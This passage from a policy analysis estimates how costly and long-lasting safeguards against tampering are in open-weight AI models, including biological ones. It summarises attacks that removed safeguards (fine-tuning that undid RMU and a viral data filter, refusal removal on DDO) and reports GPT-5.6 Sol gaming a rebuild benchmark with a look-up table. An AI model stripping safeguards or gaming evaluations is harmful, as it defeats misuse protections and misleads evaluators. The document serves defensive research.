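If the largest protein model costs $79 to restore, a model with 40 billion weights, the size of the largest Evo 2, would cost about $1,000 with a k of 1 and about $2,300 with a k of 1.3. An attacker with $10,000 could easily afford either, even before computing gets cheaper.

At 70 billion weights, the same two exponents give about $1,800 and $4,700, and at 700 billion about $18,000 and $95,000. A model with 700 billion weights would meet the three-year target of $27,000 at the slow rate only if k is at least 1.07, and the measured range extends both above and below that value. Even the highest of these figures is far below the $741,000 needed at the fast rate.

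This extrapolates far beyond the data, from 3 billion weights to more than 200 times as many, and from proteins to ordinary language. It could be wrong in either direction. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one kind of attack and say that cheaper ones plausibly exist. They also left out the cost of finding suitable data. That cost is small for proteins, because most of the data is public, but it may be much larger for other subjects.

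On the other hand, they pretrained for less than a third of the steps that the model design's original developers used. At 650 million weights, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped, having grown from 0.058 nats early on to 0.147 at the end. Large models may have been further from fully trained than small ones. In that case, a full-length run would have widened their gaps the most, and both the amount of training needed for recovery and k would be higher than these figures suggest.

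## Late 2026: how long discovery and adoption could take

The calculations so far treat a safeguard as available today, but researchers still have to find one strong enough, and developers then have to build it into their models. Computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime, so a safeguard that takes two years to find may be useless by the time it arrives.

### Subtracting the delay

The protection period runs from today, so any delay comes straight out of it. If developers start releasing protected models after D years, the protection left at that point is

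ln(S/B) / ln(r) − D

where S is the cost of removing the safeguard at today's prices, B is the attacker's budget and r is the yearly fall in cost. The table assumes an attacker with $10,000, two years of research and one year of adoption. Those two periods are illustrations, not estimates.

| Cost to remove, at today's prices | Years left at the slow rate (1.4×) | Years left at the fast rate (4.2×) |
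|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | 0 | none |
| $100,000 | 3.8 | none |
| $741,000 | 9.8 | 0 |
| $10 million | 17.5 | 1.8 |

If developers had the $741,000 safeguard now, it would last three years at the fast rate. If it arrived after a three-year delay, it would expire the day it appeared at the fast rate, but would have nearly ten years left at the slow rate. For a safeguard to last three years after the delay, removing it would have to cost $75,000 if the slow rate holds, or $55 million if the fast rate does. The $55 million figure is more than five times what Evo 2 cost to train, so no safeguard on that model could reach it.

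The fast rate of cost decline mainly matters for an attacker who trains a replacement model, because fine-tuning probably gets cheaper more slowly. At that rate, if a model costs $10 million to train today, an attacker with $10,000 could afford to train a replacement 1.8 years after the safeguard appears, however strong the safeguard is.

The formula also assumes that removing the safeguard takes the same amount of computing whichever model it protects. But developers will probably be releasing larger models in three years. If those models are ten times as large and the scaling exponent k is 1, removing the $741,000 safeguard would take ten times as much computing. At the fast rate, removal would then cost $100,000 on release instead of $10,000, which gives 1.6 years of protection. The computing needed would have to grow 74-fold in those three years for the delay not to shorten the protection.

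A safeguard would do better still if removing it always cost a fixed share of the training budget. Spending on frontier training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year, so in three years the same share would come to about $32 million, enough for 5.6 years at the fast rate. There is little sign that existing safeguards work this way, and in Rathi and Radford's experiments the share fell as models grew.

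Delay is therefore most harmful when the dangerous ability already exists. A safeguard that arrives in 2029 could still restrict abilities that first appear in that year's models, but not those already available from older models.

### Models that are already public

Developers cannot recall published weights. If a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the framework that Tse and colleagues propose can only recommend responses by others, such as the sites that host the model.

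The gap between closed and open models shows how much warning a developer might get. Epoch AI finds that, on its index of general capability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Other estimates range from 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. The gap also depends on which models are compared. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months behind one group of closed models and eight or nine months behind another.

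With a four-month lag between closed and open-weight models, a three-year process of research and adoption would have to begin 32 months before a closed model first showed the dangerous ability.

In biology, it may already be too late for some abilities. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High risk in July 2025. If open models trail by four to nine months, they reached a similar general level between November 2025 and April 2026. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI acted as a precaution and the lags mostly measure general ability, not biology. Proud and Fram (2026), who work at the AI company Reflection, take the opposite view in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. They say that open models have not yet reached the level where removing capabilities from the weights is critical, so now is the right time to test ways to do it. If they are wrong, a later safeguard could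 only limit the additional help that newer models give.

The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the potential for misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026 found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000. The staged release gave defenders some time, but a safeguard found in 2028 can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

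### Agents that can rebuild a tool

An attacker who can build an unprotected equivalent of a model doesn't need to remove the model's safeguards. Engineering used to be much of the difficulty in building specialised biological software. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio measured how much of that work AI coding agents can now do. They asked four agents to rebuild selected functions of three biological tools.

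Each agent had 12 hours, one modest GPU, the training data, and either the whole paper describing the tool or only its abstract. It had no internet access. The researchers compared the rebuilt tool with the original on one main measure, such as the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid. The table gives average scores over three attempts with the whole paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score. The costs are averages over all attempts and include computing and the agent's fees.

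| Tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed tool for designing molecules | 100.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.9 | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 109.5 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 76.7 | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | 22.8 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 18.2 | $31.24 |

The agents matched the molecule-design tool even though its code has never been public, and Claude Opus 5, given only the abstract, did as well as the original ProteinMPNN. The agents were optimising for one measure, so scores above 100 don't mean that they built a better tool.

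No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.6 by submitting a look-up table of known protein structures instead of a model that designs new ones. Almost all the structures from Claude Opus 5's two best attempts lacked beta sheets, a common protein element that appears in nearly all the original tool's output. The time limit may also have been too short, because RFdiffusion3's own training code scored zero under the same conditions.

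Muthupandiyan and colleagues caution that three tools are a small sample and that the agents may have remembered published code. An automated check found possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts. The agents also did not have to collect the training data, though they generally still had to process it. Rebuilding a large model would still take far more computing power, however good the agent.

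For small tools, though, the results mean a safeguard would protect little. None of the three tools had one, but if an agent can rebuild a tool for $20, even a perfect safeguard would delay only people who lack the training data.

Training data can cost far more than computing. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The decades of laboratory work behind its training data cost about $12 billion. That data is public, so a newcomer doesn't have to pay for it again. Three graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

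Righetti and colleagues also tested whether an agent could help someone undo a data filter. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code to fine-tune Evo 2 on the kind of viruses its developers had excluded from its training data. It took a weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. Evo 2 became much better at predicting the viruses it had been fine-tuned on. It also improved on viruses it hadn't seen, but not by a statistically significant amount.

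This is a partial recovery, and the agent had published training code that earlier researchers lacked. Other public models already do better on some tasks relevant to misuse, so the authors think the risk from this result is low. The $760 covers the whole job, including false starts and the agent's fees, and is more than 150 times the cost of the single run on the same model that Princeton CITP described. Estimates based on one successful run can therefore greatly understate an attacker's costs, but $760 is still well below a $10,000 barrier.

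### How long the search has taken so far

No one seems to have published a forecast of when researchers will find a durable safeguard. The best available evidence is the record since 2022, when Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models. The table gives dates for some of the main defences and for the results that overturned or weakened them. DDO, a recent method, is designed to mislead attackers about which part of a model's activations controls refusal.

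| Defence | Published | What happened next | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | March 2024 | Łucki and colleagues restored test scores by fine-tuning on unrelated data, September 2024 | 6 |
| RepNoise | May 2024 | Qi and colleagues broke it in some runs of the original attacks, December 2024 | 7 |
| TAR | August 2024 | Qi and colleagues recovered most of the knowledge, December 2024 | 4 |
| SDD | 2025 | Hossain and colleagues found almost no protection, February 2026 | at most 13 |
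| Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* | August 2025 | Maiwald and colleagues priced the longest attack at about $50, 2026 | not broken outright |
| SpecDef | February 2026 | Its own team proved that an informed attacker can get around it, same paper | 0 |
| DDO | September 2026 | Proud and Fram removed the refusals, November 2026 | 2 |

Other researchers overturned four of these defences for which exact dates are known, after a median of five months. That figure partly reflects how quickly somebody chose to test them. Developers also now publish more of the weaknesses themselves, as the SpecDef team did, which makes a defence seem shorter-lived even though it is no worse.

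The record supports only a crude forecast. If the time already spent searching is all one knows, and now is an arbitrary moment in a search that will eventually succeed, then after four years without success the chance of success within the next s years is

s / (4 + s)

That gives a one-in-three chance of finding a durable safeguard in the next two years and a one-in-two chance in the next four. The true chance could be zero, since nobody has proved that such a safeguard exists, or much higher if the effort grows.

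The failures are also concentrated among methods that modify a finished model, which have failed repeatedly, while methods that change pretraining have made measurable progress. In small models, token removal took about nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, and DETER took about 20 times as much. If those ratios held at 7 billion weights, an attack that costs $50 against document filtering would cost $450 against token removal and $1,000 against DETER. To meet the three-year target, the $1,000 figure would have to be 27 times higher at the slow rate and 741 times higher at the fast rate. Another 20-fold improvement would nearly close the gap at the slow rate.

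Nobody seems to have counted the people or money behind this research, but the papers suggest the effort is small. Most use models with 8 billion weights or fewer, many run each attack only once, and *Selective Capability Removal* has two authors. The industry that makes training cheaper is far larger. A modest increase in funding could therefore speed up the search for safeguards considerably, though it would hardly change how fast computing costs fall.

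AI agents could also help by automatically trying many defences and attacking each one. But the same agents make attacks and replacement models cheaper, so it isn't clear which side gains more. A risk particular to defence is that an agent told to maximise the number of fine-tuning steps a model survives could find something that defeats only the attacks in the test, much as GPT-5.6 Sol's look-up table got an excellent score without doing the task. TAR, which was designed by people, had a weakness of this kind.

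### The candidates of late 2026

Gradient sealing, which Li and colleagues published in September, tries to close the routes through which a model would learn a forbidden subject. The models they tested contain millions of small gates, each of which receives a number u and passes on φ(u). During training, the signal that tells a gate's weights how to change is

c · φ′(u) · h

where φ′(u) is the slope of the gate's response, h is its input and c depends on the rest of the model. When u is strongly negative, the slope is close to zero and the weights barely change.

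The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject to see which gates open further. The developer then restarts training from the original weights, pushing those gates towards strongly negative values whenever the model processes text about the subject. Other terms in the training objective suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ability. This avoids much of the computation needed to simulate an attack at every step.

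Li and colleagues' main test used facts about fictional authors, which the models had never learned. The attacker trained on facts about the same authors, but not the ones the defender had used. The table shows the highest score each attack reached while the model kept at least 90 per cent of its general usefulness. The score is the percentage of the forbidden text that the model could reproduce.

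| Model | No defence | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 50.1 | 27.9 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 50.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 53.7 | 86.2 |
| Qwen, 2 billion | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 66.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 98.5 | 98.4 |

Gradient sealing did not help the largest Qwen model, and the largest Llama model did worse with it than without it. The Llama result may be partly due to the 90 per cent rule, which excludes attacks that damage the model, and on another measure the method helped that model slightly. Protection was better when the defender and attacker used the same facts, but a developer can't count on an attacker doing so.

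A second test used a 7-billion-weight model that already had hazardous knowledge. Partway through a 150-step attack, the protected model scored 34.1 per cent on biology questions, compared with 65.4 for the unprotected one. A model protected with RMU scored 34.8. The attack was probably too weak to distinguish a durable defence from a fragile one, since other researchers have repeatedly undone RMU. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* ran for about 10,000 steps.

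Selective capability removal is a goal that Proud and Fram tested existing methods against, and none of the methods achieved it. They wanted to remove one ability from a finished model, keep its other abilities and withstand later attacks. Written as conditions on the edited weights θ, this requires

loss of other abilities ≤ ε, and M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ for every attack a within a budget and every question format f

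where M_f is the score on the removed ability. The requirement about formats matters because a model can fail one kind of question and pass another. After their deepest edits with RMU, models did much worse when ranking possible completions of a geographical fact. But when the researchers compared how strongly the models answered "yes" to each candidate, the true answer came first every time.

Proud and Fram tested the removal of a skill using the programming language Perl as a harmless stand-in. In all five runs, editing a single layer removed about half of the model's Perl ability while lowering its success rates in Python and Bash by less than 10 percentage points each. But after training on eight examples, each edited model regained at least half of what it had lost. Broader edits were hard to control. In one run, the share of problems the model solved fell from 45.5 to 11.4 per cent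 within six training steps, so a developer had almost no chance to stop at the right point.

They also found that testers may misjudge both the safeguard and the attack if they check the wrong version of the weights. Developers usually train models with more precise numbers than they use in the released weights, and rounding can erase small changes. In the gentlest attack on the Perl model, 82 per cent of the recovered ability disappeared when the researchers evaluated the model at the lower precision. Stronger attacks kept almost all of their gains, so rounding is no defence.

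Proud and Fram conclude that removing capabilities after training can't currently justify an open release by itself. They worked only with harmless subjects and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Among other directions, they propose concentrating knowledge of a subject in removable parts of the model during pretraining, an approach already tried in GRAM.

Sakamoto and colleagues' weight-locking method, tested on a small language model, instead makes every kind of fine-tuning more expensive. The published tests don't show that it would hold up on a model large enough to matter. None of these three lines of work has produced a method that developers can adopt now.

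### Getting every developer to use it

Even a good safeguard protects only the models that have it. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough, so one developer who declines to adopt the safeguard can undo much of the benefit.

Methods that change pretraining also take longer to adopt, because developers can't add them to a finished model. They have to wait for their next large training run, prepare the data beforehand and accept any loss of ability. Some users would move to the new model fairly soon. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But attackers have no reason to move if an older model serves them better.

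Developers have no common standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues found that some had detailed safety frameworks while others had little in place. One company can release a model with minimal testing even if another considers it too dangerous to publish. A later article by Özcan and colleagues, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, gives the example of gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed its release to test the model under malicious fine-tuning, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

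Voluntary safety measures have also spread slowly in biology. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biological models for safety before release, but Righetti and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that developers did so in fewer than 2.5 per cent of releases. Testing costs less than redesigning pretraining, so a voluntary safeguard that requires a redesign might spread even more slowly.

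People also remove safeguards soon after a release. According to Özcan and colleagues, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since OpenAI released it. Making safeguards more expensive to remove might reduce that number, since few hobbyists would spend $27,000 on something they plan to give away, but anyone can use a version without safeguards once a single copy is published.

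Tse and colleagues propose three zones for release decisions. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the model's safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict release or phase it in, for example by first giving access to vetted researchers or offering the model through a hosted service. In the red zone, the developer suspends release. Because safeguards are fragile, the framework sets lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. It doesn't quantify how hard a safeguard should be to remove, so a developer who built a stronger one wouldn't know whether it was enough to move a model from yellow to green.

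Governments could make adoption compulsory. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that an American ban on dangerous models could cover the sites that host their weights and the cloud companies that run them. Dangerous models would still circulate underground, but ordinary companies would have little reason to use them. According to the article, developers and data centres abroad are the harder problem, and solving it requires cooperation, particularly with China. Several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so without that cooperation a compulsory safeguard would miss many of the most important models.

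### Whether to keep looking

Research on safeguards can still be useful despite the timing argument, because a barrier that lasts only a year can give software companies time to fix vulnerabilities or governments time to introduce new controls. Security researchers told WNYC for *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that companies using the best closed models to find and patch flaws may still have an advantage over attackers with open ones. Safeguards that slow attackers down would help preserve that advantage.

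Safeguards also deter people who wouldn't go to much trouble to remove them, provided nobody has published an unprotected copy. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss the technical methods, and want the companies that publish open models to invest as seriously in safeguards as in releases. Research now would mainly benefit future models with abilities that today's lack. At the slow rate, there would be enough time to protect those models even if the search took four more years and adoption took one more. The $741,000 safeguard would then still withstand an attacker with $10,000 for another 7.8 years.

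The case for shifting effort elsewhere is strongest in biology. Righetti and colleagues recommend verifying the users of powerful biological models, screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting access to dangerous new data about pathogens. Cheaper computing doesn't make it easier to get past a company that refuses to synthesise a sequence, although screening has to keep up with sequences designed by AI.

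These measures have gaps too. A developer who restricts a model to verified users is no longer releasing it openly, and the ReproBAIT results show that agents can reproduce some functions of a simple tool even when its weights and code are private. Restricting new data doesn't affect data that is already public. Abusive images and cyberattacks also involve no physical product that a supplier could withhold. A safeguard in the weights would be especially useful against these harms, but data filtering, the most durable method so far, seems to work worst for behaviour and general skills.

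For biological misuse, defences outside the model deserve the larger share of new effort because they would still work against someone using a model that is already public. Research on safeguards is still worth funding, with priority for pretraining methods and for models that don't yet exist. A few years' delay from safeguards helps most if people use the time to build the outside defences.
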